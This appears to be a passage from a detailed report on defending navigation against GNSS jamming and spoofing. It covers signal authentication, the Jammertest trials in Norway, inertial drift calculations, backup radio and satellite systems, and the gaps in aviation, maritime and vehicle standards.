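With SAS, a receiver can check whether a distance was genuine only 10 seconds or more after the signal arrived, and it gets a new key only every 30 seconds. Between checks, a ship doing 15 knots travels about 230 metres, and an airliner at 850 km/h about 7 km. SAS is therefore better suited to confirming a position than to continuous steering. The receiver also needs an occasional internet connection to download the files, and neither SAS nor OSNMA can help when jamming blocks the signal.

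Until September 2026, only two satellites transmitted the encrypted signal, and the two were never visible at once from any place on Earth. Galan-Figueras and colleagues could still calculate an authenticated time because their antenna's position was precisely surveyed. This left the clock error as the only unknown, so they needed only one equation, which one satellite could provide.

An authenticated position followed on 16 September. For two hours, five satellites, one more than the minimum needed for a position, broadcast the encrypted signal over Europe. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that receivers in the Netherlands and on the Norwegian island of Andøya used it to calculate where they were. ESA, which helped to design the service, gives no figure for accuracy in the announcement. But the test showed that the method works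 with ordinary Galileo satellites in orbit and under deliberate interference. The EU's space agency plans to validate the service in 2027 before declaring it operational.

### Jammertest

The Norwegian half of that trial took place at Jammertest, which Norwegian authorities hold every year around the village of Bleik on Andøya. Broadcasting interference outdoors is illegal almost everywhere, so manufacturers can rarely test their equipment against it. At Bleik, mountains to the east shield the mainland from the interference, and the nearest land to the west is Jan Mayen, about 1,000 km away.

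The 2026 event ran from 14 to 18 September, according to GIM International's *Jammertest returns to Andøya for large-scale GNSS resilience trials*. The organisers carried out hundreds of jamming and spoofing attacks. *Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the organisers, describes four test areas: one for powerful jamming and advanced spoofing, one for small jammers, one for convoys of vehicles, and a working airport where aircraft, helicopters and drones fly approaches during jamming. The organisers publish the test plan beforehand and a log of every transmission afterwards, so that participants can match their equipment's behaviour to the signals transmitted at the time.

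In 2025 the event had 360 participants from 120 organisations and more than 20 countries, according to heise online's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic* (2025). Kongsberg, a Norwegian technology company, describes the event in *Jammertest 2026* as a chance to test the sensors that ships use to hold a fixed position. During the tests, an air ambulance helicopter recorded how jamming affected its instruments, according to *The invisible war* by FFI, Norway's defence research institute. The data will go into a tool to warn pilots, who can share the warnings through an app.

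Jammertest produces no public ranking of receivers. The organisers do not collect information about participants' weaknesses and rely on them to publish what they find. This probably makes companies more willing to bring equipment that might fail, but it also lets them publicise only their successes. The organisers would like surviving Jammertest to become a selling point, but that claim would mean little without a common pass mark. Tomas Levin, who heads the event, says in ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* that the goal is for every receiver to be "knocked out at some point". A buyer would therefore need to know which tests a product survived and how it behaved in the tests it failed.

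### How inertial navigation drifts

Airliners and many larger ships already carry inertial navigation systems. These keep working during interference if GNSS is not correcting them, but their errors grow quickly.

Suppose an accelerometer has a small constant error, or bias, b. The computer adds up acceleration to get speed, and adds up speed to get distance. After time t, the speed is therefore wrong by bt and the position by

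x = ½bt²

A bias b of one thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity is 0.0098 m/s². After one minute without GNSS, the position is wrong by about 18 metres. After ten minutes, the error is a hundred times as large, about 1.8 km.

The formula is accurate for the first ten minutes or so, but then overstates the error in horizontal position. An inertial system has to subtract gravity from what its accelerometers measure, and it uses its estimated position to work out which way is down. Once that position is wrong, so is the direction, and a little gravity shows up as a false horizontal acceleration. This acceleration happens to pull the estimate back towards the truth. With R as the Earth's radius, the error becomes

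x = (bR/g)(1 − cos(t√(g/R)))

| Time without GNSS | Simple formula | With the effect of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 m | 18 m |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 1.7 km |
| 20 minutes | 7.1 km | 5.9 km |
| 42 minutes | 31 km | 12.7 km |

The error peaks after about 42 minutes and then shrinks, completing a cycle every 84 minutes. The height error has no such correction and grows faster and faster, so aircraft also measure height with a barometer. Both formulas also assume that the bias is constant and always points the same way over the ground, but a vehicle that turns round will cancel some of the error.

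Gyroscopes cause a separate error, which often matters more. If a gyroscope drifts, the system's estimate of which way is level gradually becomes less accurate, and the system records part of gravity as motion. The position error at first grows with the cube of time. A drift of 10 degrees an hour gives an error of about 17 metres after one minute, about the same as the accelerometer error in the example, but 17 km after ten minutes.

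Engineers divide inertial equipment into grades. Manufacturers draw the lines differently, so these are rough figures:

| Grade | Accelerometer bias | Gyroscope drift | Error after 10 minutes from the accelerometer alone | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.00005 g | 0.01° an hour | 90 m | Airliners |
| Tactical | 0.001 g | 1–10° an hour | 1.8 km | Survey equipment, larger drones |
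| Consumer | 0.01 g | 100° an hour | 18 km | Phones, small drones |

Over several hours, a gyroscope that drifts by 0.01 degrees an hour adds about a kilometre of position error per hour, which is accurate enough for an airliner to cross an ocean. A small drone with consumer sensors may lose track of its position within a minute or two unless its camera helps. Software can reduce the error by estimating the sensors' biases while GNSS is still reliable and subtracting them afterwards, but the biases change with temperature and vibration. The software must also stop using GNSS to update its estimates once spoofing begins.

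### Matching radar and camera images to a map

If a vehicle can recognise its surroundings on a stored map, each match gives a new position unaffected by errors in the previous one. A ship's officer does this matching by hand with radar, but an uncrewed vessel needs software to do it.

*Voyant Demos GPS-Denied Navigation on Autonomous Vessel for UK MOD* (MarineLink, October 2026) reported a trial of such software in the Solent, the strait between the Isle of Wight and the English mainland. Voyant, which grew out of the University of Liverpool, installed its software on a Kraken K3 Scout, an uncrewed surface vessel, and demonstrated it for Britain's Ministry of Defence. The report is Voyant's own account.

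Voyant's software uses a particle filter. Such a filter generally starts with many guesses about the vessel's position and shifts each one as the vessel moves. It then compares the radar picture with what the map predicts for each guess and drops the guesses that don't match. After enough rounds, the remaining guesses should cluster around the true position.

Voyant calls the demonstration a success but gives no figures for accuracy, distance covered or time. An image from the testing shows the software's estimate next to the GNSS position, so the company had the data to calculate an error. GNSS was evidently working for at least part of the testing, which suggests that the company was testing how well the software finds a position rather than how the vessel responds to interference. The Solent suits the method because it has coast on both sides. On the open sea, radar has nothing to match,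 and IALA notes that a low-lying coast may need added radar beacons to give strong enough echoes.

On land, cameras and lidar can locate a vehicle by matching its surroundings to a stored map. Robotaxis already carry passengers using lidar maps. A drone can compare pictures of the ground with stored aerial images, and companies sell equipment for this, but it is not standard on consumer drones. Camera matching can fail in darkness, cloud or fresh snow, or over open water.

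Interference on GNSS frequencies does not affect radar or cameras, but these sensors do not supply precise time, and the software may still need GNSS to choose the right part of the map.

### Radio from the ground

Ground stations can supply positions by radio, much as satellites do. They are closer and more powerful than satellites, and most use frequencies far from those of GNSS, so the same interference is unlikely to disable both. IALA compares three systems for ships:

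| System | Frequency | Range from a station | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| eLoran | 100 kHz | 1,000–1,600 km | 10–20 m with local corrections |
| R-Mode on medium-frequency beacons | 300 kHz | 200–300 km | 10–20 m |
| R-Mode on VDES | 160 MHz | 40 km | 10–20 m |

eLoran is a modern version of Loran, which guided ships and aircraft for decades before GPS displaced it. Its long waves follow the curve of the Earth, so a few stations can cover a whole sea. It also supplies time to within 100 nanoseconds, good enough for telecommunications and power grids. Its weakness is that hardly any country still broadcasts it. Britain ended its positioning service in 2015 and kept one station, which can supply time but not a position. In 2025 the government announced £71 million for a new national programme. China reportedly completed a national network in 2024.

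R-Mode adds a timing signal to existing coastal radio beacons and ship communication stations, which avoids much of the cost of building new ones. Trials have gone well, but at the end of 2023 IALA reported that the standards were unfinished and no shipboard equipment was on sale. The coverage would suit the Baltic, where ships are rarely far from land, better than the middle of an ocean.

Aviation's equivalent is DME, the network of ground beacons that airliners already use. With suitable beacons in range, it can keep an airliner within about a nautical mile of its route. That is accurate enough for flying between airports but not for landing in poor visibility. Most small drones and ships have no DME equipment.

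### Satellites in low orbit

A satellite 500 km up is about 40 times closer to the ground than a GPS satellite. If both transmitted with the same power, the lower satellite would deliver a signal about 1,600 times stronger when it passed overhead, and correspondingly harder to jam. But low satellites cross the sky in minutes, and each covers only a small part of the Earth, so a global service needs many of them.

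ESA is testing the idea with two demonstration satellites called Celeste. Both passed over Andøya during the 2026 Jammertest. ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) reports preliminary results showing that receivers picked up the satellites' signals even during interference. This is encouraging, but navigation requires more than picking up a signal, and two satellites cannot supply a full position in the usual way.

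Another approach is to navigate using satellites built for other purposes. Zak Kassas, an electrical engineer who studies alternatives to GPS, argues in The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that receivers can find their position from the signals of internet satellites such as Starlink and from mobile phone masts. The satellites are already in orbit, and their operator doesn't need to cooperate. But an operator that hasn't committed to supporting navigation can change its signals at any time, which makes this approach hard to approve for an airliner or a crewless ship. Kassas says the methods are still under development, so the headline's "can be solved" is premature.

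A commercial timing service already uses Iridium's communications satellites, but no low-orbit system is yet a general civilian replacement for GNSS. IALA concluded in 2023 that no single backup met the needs of every stage of a voyage, which still seems right. An ocean-going ship might use inertial navigation far from land, eLoran or R-Mode near a coast where either is available, and radar in a strait. ESA (2026) signed contracts on 27 October with three Norwegian companies to work on resilient ship navigation, resilient drone operations and the simulation of interference.

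### Recovering afterwards

When GNSS returns, a vehicle has to check whether the signal is genuine. If its inertial system has drifted by 1.8 km, the true position will appear to be about 1.8 km out. Software that only looks for disagreement may reject the true signal, or accept a false one that happens to be closer to the inertial estimate. The software can allow for drift by accepting any GNSS position within the inertial system's likely error, but that error grows with every minute. A radar fix or map match is a much better test because its accuracy does not depend on how long the interference lasted.

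The receiver must also delete any false orbit data it has stored, which on some aircraft has required a full reset. Authentication should help keep false data out, because a receiver that stores only signed data would reject it. OSNMA does not yet authenticate GPS data, which most airliners rely on. The European GNSS Service Centre says that a future version will, but the present rule against relying on OSNMA alone for safety-critical purposes would still apply.

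Networks that take their time from satellites also need backups and a way to detect spoofing. During an outage, a mobile network or power grid can keep time with a good local clock, an atomic reference or a fibre-optic link to a clock elsewhere. Cheaper clocks drift too far sooner. If an operator notices spoofing, the backup clock can take over. Otherwise, the network may distribute the wrong time until the spoofing ends, and its records from that period will need correcting.

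TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026) recounts how the Norwegian Metrology Service demonstrated the problem at the 2024 Jammertest. The 40-minute demonstration moved the test site's reported position, not a helicopter's as the headline says, into the Norwegian Sea. Anyone could see that change on a map, but to measure the timing error, a matter of nanoseconds, the team had to compare a clock that used GNSS with another that received its time by optical fibre from outside the test area.

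## What resilience standards require

Few of these defences are compulsory. Binding rules, such as treaties and EU regulations, can require manufacturers to build them in or airlines and shipowners to buy them. Certification standards set the tests that equipment must pass before an authority approves it. Companies do not have to follow voluntary standards or guidance.

A law can also make a technical standard compulsory by referring to it, as the EU does for marine equipment. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 13th session of the International Maritime Organization's Sub-Committee* (2026) explains that Implementing Regulation 2025/1533 sets performance requirements and testing standards for ships' navigation equipment, including satellite receivers.

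No standard now in force appears to require satellite receivers on airliners or ships to pass a spoofing test, though standards for road vehicles come closer to requiring one.

### Receivers on aircraft

ICAO's technical standards bind its member states unless a state gives notice that its own rules differ. They mostly define the signals that aircraft may use. ICAO expects standards for Galileo's signed navigation messages to apply from 2028. Standards for signing the messages of satellite-based augmentation systems, which broadcast corrections to GNSS, should follow in 2029. ICAO describes this second kind of signing as optional. Neither standard will by itself require airlines to fit receivers that check signatures.

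Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, write the standards for aircraft satellite navigation receivers. Aviation authorities cite these standards in technical standard orders, the documents under which they approve equipment.

Receivers now in service follow standards written for a single GPS frequency. These standards require receivers to keep working up to a set level of noise, which covers weak jamming. CANSO points out that spoofed signals can cause problems at much lower levels because they resemble genuine ones, and that current avionics do not detect spoofing automatically.

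Other aircraft systems compare GNSS with other sensors, but these checks were "designed for signal failures", according to *GNSS RFI*, a presentation by a senior Boeing engineer (Murphy, 2026). Nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing. Many aircraft functions use the GNSS time and date with no cross-check.

Approval under the existing standards does not guarantee that a receiver will recover from interference. Boeing monitored 886 aircraft, nearly all of them 777s, on 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025. About 30% of the flights had symptoms of interference, and 8% of those, or about 7,200 flights, had not recovered before landing. Approved receivers recovered from a false time or date in 45% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. Murphy warns against comparing models directly, because they were exposed to different interference, but no model recovered every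 time.

The new receiver standard is called ED-259B in Europe and DO-401A in the United States. An earlier version, EUROCAE's *ED-259A* (2023), contains no specifications for production approval, so manufacturers cannot use it to get a receiver approved. The new version will cover Galileo's signatures, robustness to jamming and spoofing, and detection of interference. According to EUROCONTROL, it will also require receivers to recover after leaving the affected area. Murphy expected publication in early 2027, while the official schedule in RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee SC-159* (2026) gives June.

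RTCA has three related standards under way:

- An antenna standard due in June 2027 will deal with jamming on one frequency. RTCA wants the antenna to work with equipment already on aircraft, with as few changes as possible.
- A second antenna standard, due in March 2030, will cover two frequencies. The committee will also consider antennas that measure the direction of a signal.
- A standard for inertial systems that use GNSS corrections is due in September 2028. It will cover detection, mitigation and recovery for both jamming and spoofing, and define a common output to tell other systems that interference is present.

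The inertial standard addresses one of the worst weaknesses on modern airliners, which is that a false position can corrupt their hybrid units in flight. But all of these standards only allow an authority to approve a product, and an airline can normally keep using equipment that is already approved.

### EASA's bulletin and the ground aids

An aviation authority can force changes to aircraft already in service by issuing an airworthiness directive. EASA has not issued one for satellite navigation interference. The recommendations in its bulletin 2022-02R4, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), are not mandatory. EASA does not currently consider interference an unsafe condition that would justify a directive, but says one may follow.

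EASA's recommendations apply to existing aircraft. Airlines may normally fly with certain equipment out of order. Before a flight into an area affected by interference, EASA recommends that they check that every backup for GNSS works, and that the backup for any broken system doesn't rely on GNSS. The only exception is a single flight to a place where the repair can be made. EASA also recommends that manufacturers assess what happens when interference affects several systems at once. Neither recommendation includes a test or a pass mark.

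Under the bulletin, national authorities should "ensure" that ground aids (instrument landing systems and radio beacons) stay available as required, while the companies that run air navigation should only "consider" keeping them.

The binding duty is in the EU's regulation on performance-based navigation, in which aircraft fly to a required accuracy, usually with GNSS. Article 6 requires air navigation providers to have other means of providing their services if GNSS fails, including a network of conventional aids. It does not distinguish between jamming, spoofing and satellite faults, or specify how many aids are enough. CANSO notes that ICAO has not defined a minimum network either.

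Article 5 of the same regulation, however, will largely end the use of conventional procedures in normal operations from June 2030, including the most basic category of instrument landing. The ground equipment could then remain as a contingency measure that crews and controllers rarely practise using. EUROCONTROL recognises the problem in its action plan, under which EASA was to propose an amendment in the third quarter of 2026 and issue its formal opinion in 2027.

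### What a ship has to carry

SOLAS regulation V/19 requires ships of every size within the treaty's scope, including older ones, to be able to find their position automatically, using satellites, ground stations or some other means. The equipment must be "suitable for use at all times throughout the intended voyage", as MarineLink quotes the rule. The rule does not mention jamming or spoofing.

In practice, a satellite receiver alone satisfies the rule. One could argue that a receiver is not suitable "at all times" on a voyage through the Gulf. If flag states read the rule this way, many ships would need a second automatic source of position, and none is on sale for most routes.

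SOLAS regulation V/19 does more for resilience through the other equipment it requires. Ships must have a magnetic compass and a way to take bearings, and those of 300 gross tonnage and above generally need radar and an echo sounder. This equipment allows a ship's position to be found without satellites, but only if someone aboard works it out. A crewless ship must meet the same equipment rules, and the MASS Code adds no test of its position.

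Another regulation, V/18, requires type approval for navigation equipment and allows flag states to exempt equipment installed before a new performance standard. The IMO's standard for GPS receivers requires a warning within five seconds of losing position. The corresponding tests, in the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61108 series, also check that the ship's own radar and satellite communications do not disable the receiver. A receiver that passes should give a prompt warning if jamming makes it lose position. The tests do not show whether it would accept a counterfeit signal.

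IMO resolution MSC.401(95), adopted in 2015, sets performance standards for receivers that combine several navigation systems, including ground-based ones. It applies to combined receivers installed from the end of 2017. But a shipowner can still satisfy SOLAS regulation V/19 with a simpler receiver, and the IEC does not appear to have published a test standard specifically for the combined type.

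The companion guidelines, MSC.1/Circ.1575 of 2017, describe how software should process position and time data from a ship's sensors. They set three levels of checking for that data. At the low level, the software tests whether each source is plausible by itself. At the medium level, it compares sources whose errors have different causes, the check most likely to expose spoofing. At the high level, it also estimates how large the position error could be. The guidelines are not compulsory, so a ship can comply with SOLAS without meeting any of these levels.

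### The IMO's unfinished work and Britain's advice

In June 2026, the IMO's navigation sub-committee worked on standards for ship receivers with better integrity monitoring. *Brief* (2026), from the classification society ABS, reports that members found the draft accuracy and integrity requirements too prescriptive and sent them back to a working group. *The IMO sub-committee on navigation, communications, search and rescue (NCSR 13)*, from DNV, another classification society, gives April 2027 as the next date.

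The sub-committee finished a standard for R-Mode receivers, which use ground stations. The Maritime Safety Committee is due to consider it in December. According to ABS, members agreed that R-Mode should be a voluntary supplement to GNSS. The EU's draft required a position accurate to 100 metres 95% of the time, and time accurate to 100 nanoseconds. The position requirement is much looser than the 10 to 20 metres IALA expects from the system, but still tight enough to expose spoofing that shifts ships' reported positions by kilometres.

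Governments have no firm duty to build the stations. SOLAS, as quoted by IALA, requires each government to provide such navigation aids "as it deems practical and necessary". This is much weaker than the EU's aviation rule, which specifies a network of conventional aids.

On 1 October 2026, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency issued Guidance Note 719, which covers both jamming and spoofing and applies to ships and equipment already in use. According to Yachting Monthly, it encourages shipowners, ports and others to review their contingency arrangements and keep up navigation practices that work without GNSS. The note is advisory and requires no drills or tests.

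The MCA thinks that many alternatives to GNSS are unlikely to be available at scale soon. IALA's *Report on the Workshop on future radionavigation and radiocommunication systems* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that more resilient technologies "are available now". Both can be right, since a technology that works in trials may still lack approved receivers and coastal stations. The MCA's view is more useful to a shipowner planning next year's voyages.

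Ports also need attention because SOLAS rules on what ships carry do not cover a port's own equipment. Government research from 2023, cited by Yachting Monthly, estimated that a seven-day GNSS outage would cost Britain's maritime industry £1.5 billion, of which £1.31 billion would fall on port operations.

### Road vehicles and drones

Manufacturers need approval under the UN's vehicle regulations to sell new models in countries that apply them. Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, lists spoofed GNSS messages among the threats that manufacturers must consider. The matching measure is to verify that incoming messages are authentic and intact. Manufacturers must test their security measures before approval, but they choose much of the test, and the regulation sets no limit on position error. A car probably cannot authenticate civilian GPS signals that carry no signature, so a manufacturer would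 have to justify another measure, such as comparison with other sensors.

Regulation 155 is the clearest binding rule on spoofing in any of these sectors. However, it treats spoofing as a cyberattack on a vehicle, so a manufacturer may consider only criminals with small transmitters and overlook military interference that covers a whole city for weeks.

Regulation 144, on automatic emergency calls, deals with loss of position more directly. Its tests include blocking the satellite signal for 60 seconds and measuring how quickly the receiver finds it again. This resembles the signal loss in a tunnel or during brief jamming, but not spoofing. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to recognise when it can no longer operate safely and hand over to the driver, or stop if the driver does not respond. That would cover a GNSS failure if the system depended on GNSS, but the regulation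 has no specific test for one.

Guidance for drones is more limited. The product and flight rules cover some consequences of a lost position, but users told the EU's space agency, EUSPA, that they lack standards for GNSS in drone navigation (*Report on Aviation and Drones*).

### The American resilience levels

The US Department of Homeland Security took a different approach in its Resilient PNT Conformance Framework, first published in 2020. It applies to any equipment that supplies position or time, from a ship's receiver to a power grid's clock, and grades the equipment by what happens during and after a threat. Each level includes the requirements of those below it:

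1. The equipment can recover after the threat has gone. A user can clear its memory and return it to normal.
2. It keeps giving a position or time during the threat, though the error may grow without limit. It identifies compromised sources, stops using them and recovers automatically.
3. The error stays within a known limit during the threat. One corrupted source cannot corrupt another, and the equipment checks its sources against each other.
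4. Performance does not degrade at all, because the equipment uses different technologies that the same threat cannot disable together.

The levels correspond to many of the failures on aircraft and ships. An airliner receiver that has to go back to the manufacturer after spoofing would probably not meet even level 1. A hybrid inertial unit that follows a false GNSS position does not meet level 3. A small drone with no other way to find its position cannot reach level 4, however good its receiver.

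The framework describes outcomes but prescribes no test procedure. The department handed it to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to turn into an international standard, P1952 (Industrial Cyber, *DHS shifts PNT conformance framework to the IEEE for improved standards development*). IEEE authorised the project in May 2021. *IEEE Working Group for Resilient User Equipment in Positioning, Navigation, and Timing* (Arnold, Savage and colleagues, 2024) still found no generally accepted standard for resilient equipment. ATIS's *Industry Update on the IEEE P1952 Standard* (2026) described the work as ongoing in May 2026.

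IEEE's *Standard for Resilient Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) User Equipment* would let users choose a level of resilience to suit their budget, their tolerance for risk and the importance of the application. This flexibility makes sense for a standard that has to serve both banks and ferries. But a ferry's passengers and the people on nearby ships also bear the risk, without having a say in the choice.

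### The documents compared

| Document | Kind and status | Jamming or spoofing? | Test? | Does it apply to equipment already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO satellite navigation standards | Binding on states; signature standards due 2028–29 | Spoofing, in part, from 2028 | Not of spoofing | No |
| Existing GPS receiver standards for aircraft | Certification; in force | Jamming, up to a set level | Yes | Yes, as the basis of its approval |
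| ED-259B / DO-401A | Certification; due 2027 | Both | Yes | No |
| First antenna standard | Certification; due 2027 | Jamming | Yes | Airlines may retrofit |
| GNSS-aided inertial standard | Certification; due 2028 | Both | Yes | No |
| EASA bulletin 2022-02R4 | Guidance; current | Both | No | Yes |
| EU performance-based navigation rule, Article 6 | Binding; amendment planned | Any loss of GNSS | No | Yes, ground aids |
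| SOLAS V/19 | Binding; in force | Neither by name | Only through type approval | Yes |
| IMO GPS standard and IEC 61108 tests | Certification; in force | Loss of position, not spoofing | Yes | Flag states may exempt it |
| MSC.401(95) | Performance standard for an optional receiver; in force | Indirectly, by combining systems | No dedicated IEC test known | Only if installed since the end of 2017 |
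| MSC.1/Circ.1575 | Guidance; current | Indirectly, by checking data | No | Optional |
| R-Mode receiver standard | Voluntary; before the IMO in December 2026 | Backup for both | Performance limits only | No |
| MCA Guidance Note 719 | Guidance; current | Both | No | Yes |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding; in force | Spoofing | Yes, largely the manufacturer's choice | No |
| UN Regulation 144 | Binding; in force | Short loss of signal | Yes | No |
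| UN Regulation 157 | Binding; in force | Neither by name | Not of GNSS loss | No |
| US Conformance Framework | Voluntary; basis for P1952 | Both | No | Optional |
| IEEE P1952 | Voluntary; unfinished in May 2026 | Both | Not settled | Optional |

The documents that cover both jamming and spoofing are either advice, voluntary or unfinished.

### Standards written for faults

The older standards neglect spoofing because they were designed to protect users from faulty satellites. Integrity monitoring depends on estimates of how often satellites fail, and on the assumption that they mostly fail one at a time.

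Suppose a receiver uses ten satellites, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of being faulty at any moment. The chance that at least one is faulty is about one in 10,000. If the faults are independent, the chance that two or more are faulty at once is only about one in 220 million. A designer can therefore concentrate on finding a single faulty satellite and calculate how far the position can be trusted. But one spoofing transmitter can supply false signals for all ten at once, so the calculation no longer holds. Spoofing also has no failure rate that a designer could use instead, because it depends on what an armed force decides to do.

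The newer integrity method that the IMO is considering has the same starting point. ABS describes it as using spare satellite measurements to "detect and exclude faulty signals". It will help ships near harbours when a satellite fails, but it is not protection against spoofing.

### Why regulators and manufacturers are cautious

New equipment takes years to enter service after its standard is finished. ICAO expects the first operational use of the new dual-frequency receivers between 2032 and 2035, at least nine years after the first version of their standard. Older aircraft may keep their existing receivers for many years after that. The delay comes despite early warnings, as Murphy traces ICAO's recommendations on GNSS vulnerability back to 2003.

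The delay is partly due to the variety of aircraft. EUROCONTROL states that individual technical solutions for every aircraft type are impossible in the short term. This may help explain EASA's reluctance to issue a directive, which could only ground an aircraft that had no approved fix or restrict where it flew.

A hasty change could also create new failures. For example, an antenna that suppresses interference may slightly alter the genuine signals too, and so the distances the receiver measures. Murphy calls protecting integrity while the antenna is active a "major issue". A receiver that rejects suspicious signals may also reject genuine ones, perhaps during a landing approach in fog.

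Boeing's figures are consistent with this concern. The GLU-2100, a newer receiver than the GLU-920, recovered from position errors in 95% of cases, compared with 74% for the GLU-920. But it recovered from date and time errors in only 45% of cases, compared with 52% for the older receiver. Different exposure could explain the second gap, but it would be unwise to assume that newer equipment is better in every way. Boeing is working on further updates to the GLU-2100 and changes to terrain warning and hybrid inertial systems.

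IMO members also want to avoid making working equipment illegal. In June they declined to amend the old standard for gyrocompasses, partly because nobody had reported significant problems with the mechanical type, and favoured a separate standard for newer fibre-optic ones. That was reasonable for a compass with a good record, but satellite receivers don't have one. The Royal Institute of Navigation wants manufacturers and the IMO to strengthen standards urgently, according to Lloyd's List's *Report links lower GNSS interference by targeting equipment vulnerabilities*.

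These reasons justify long testing of antennas and of software that decides which signals to reject. They are much weaker reasons to delay requiring that a receiver recover after interference, or that a user be able to clear its memory. Such a requirement changes little about how the receiver behaves in normal use, and a laboratory can test it without broadcasting anything. EUROCONTROL's plan targets 2028 for EASA rulemaking on the recovery of aircraft receivers, but leaves upgrades that detect and report spoofing until after 2030. The IMO could add a similar recovery test to its standards for ships' receivers without waiting for R-Mode stations or new satellites.
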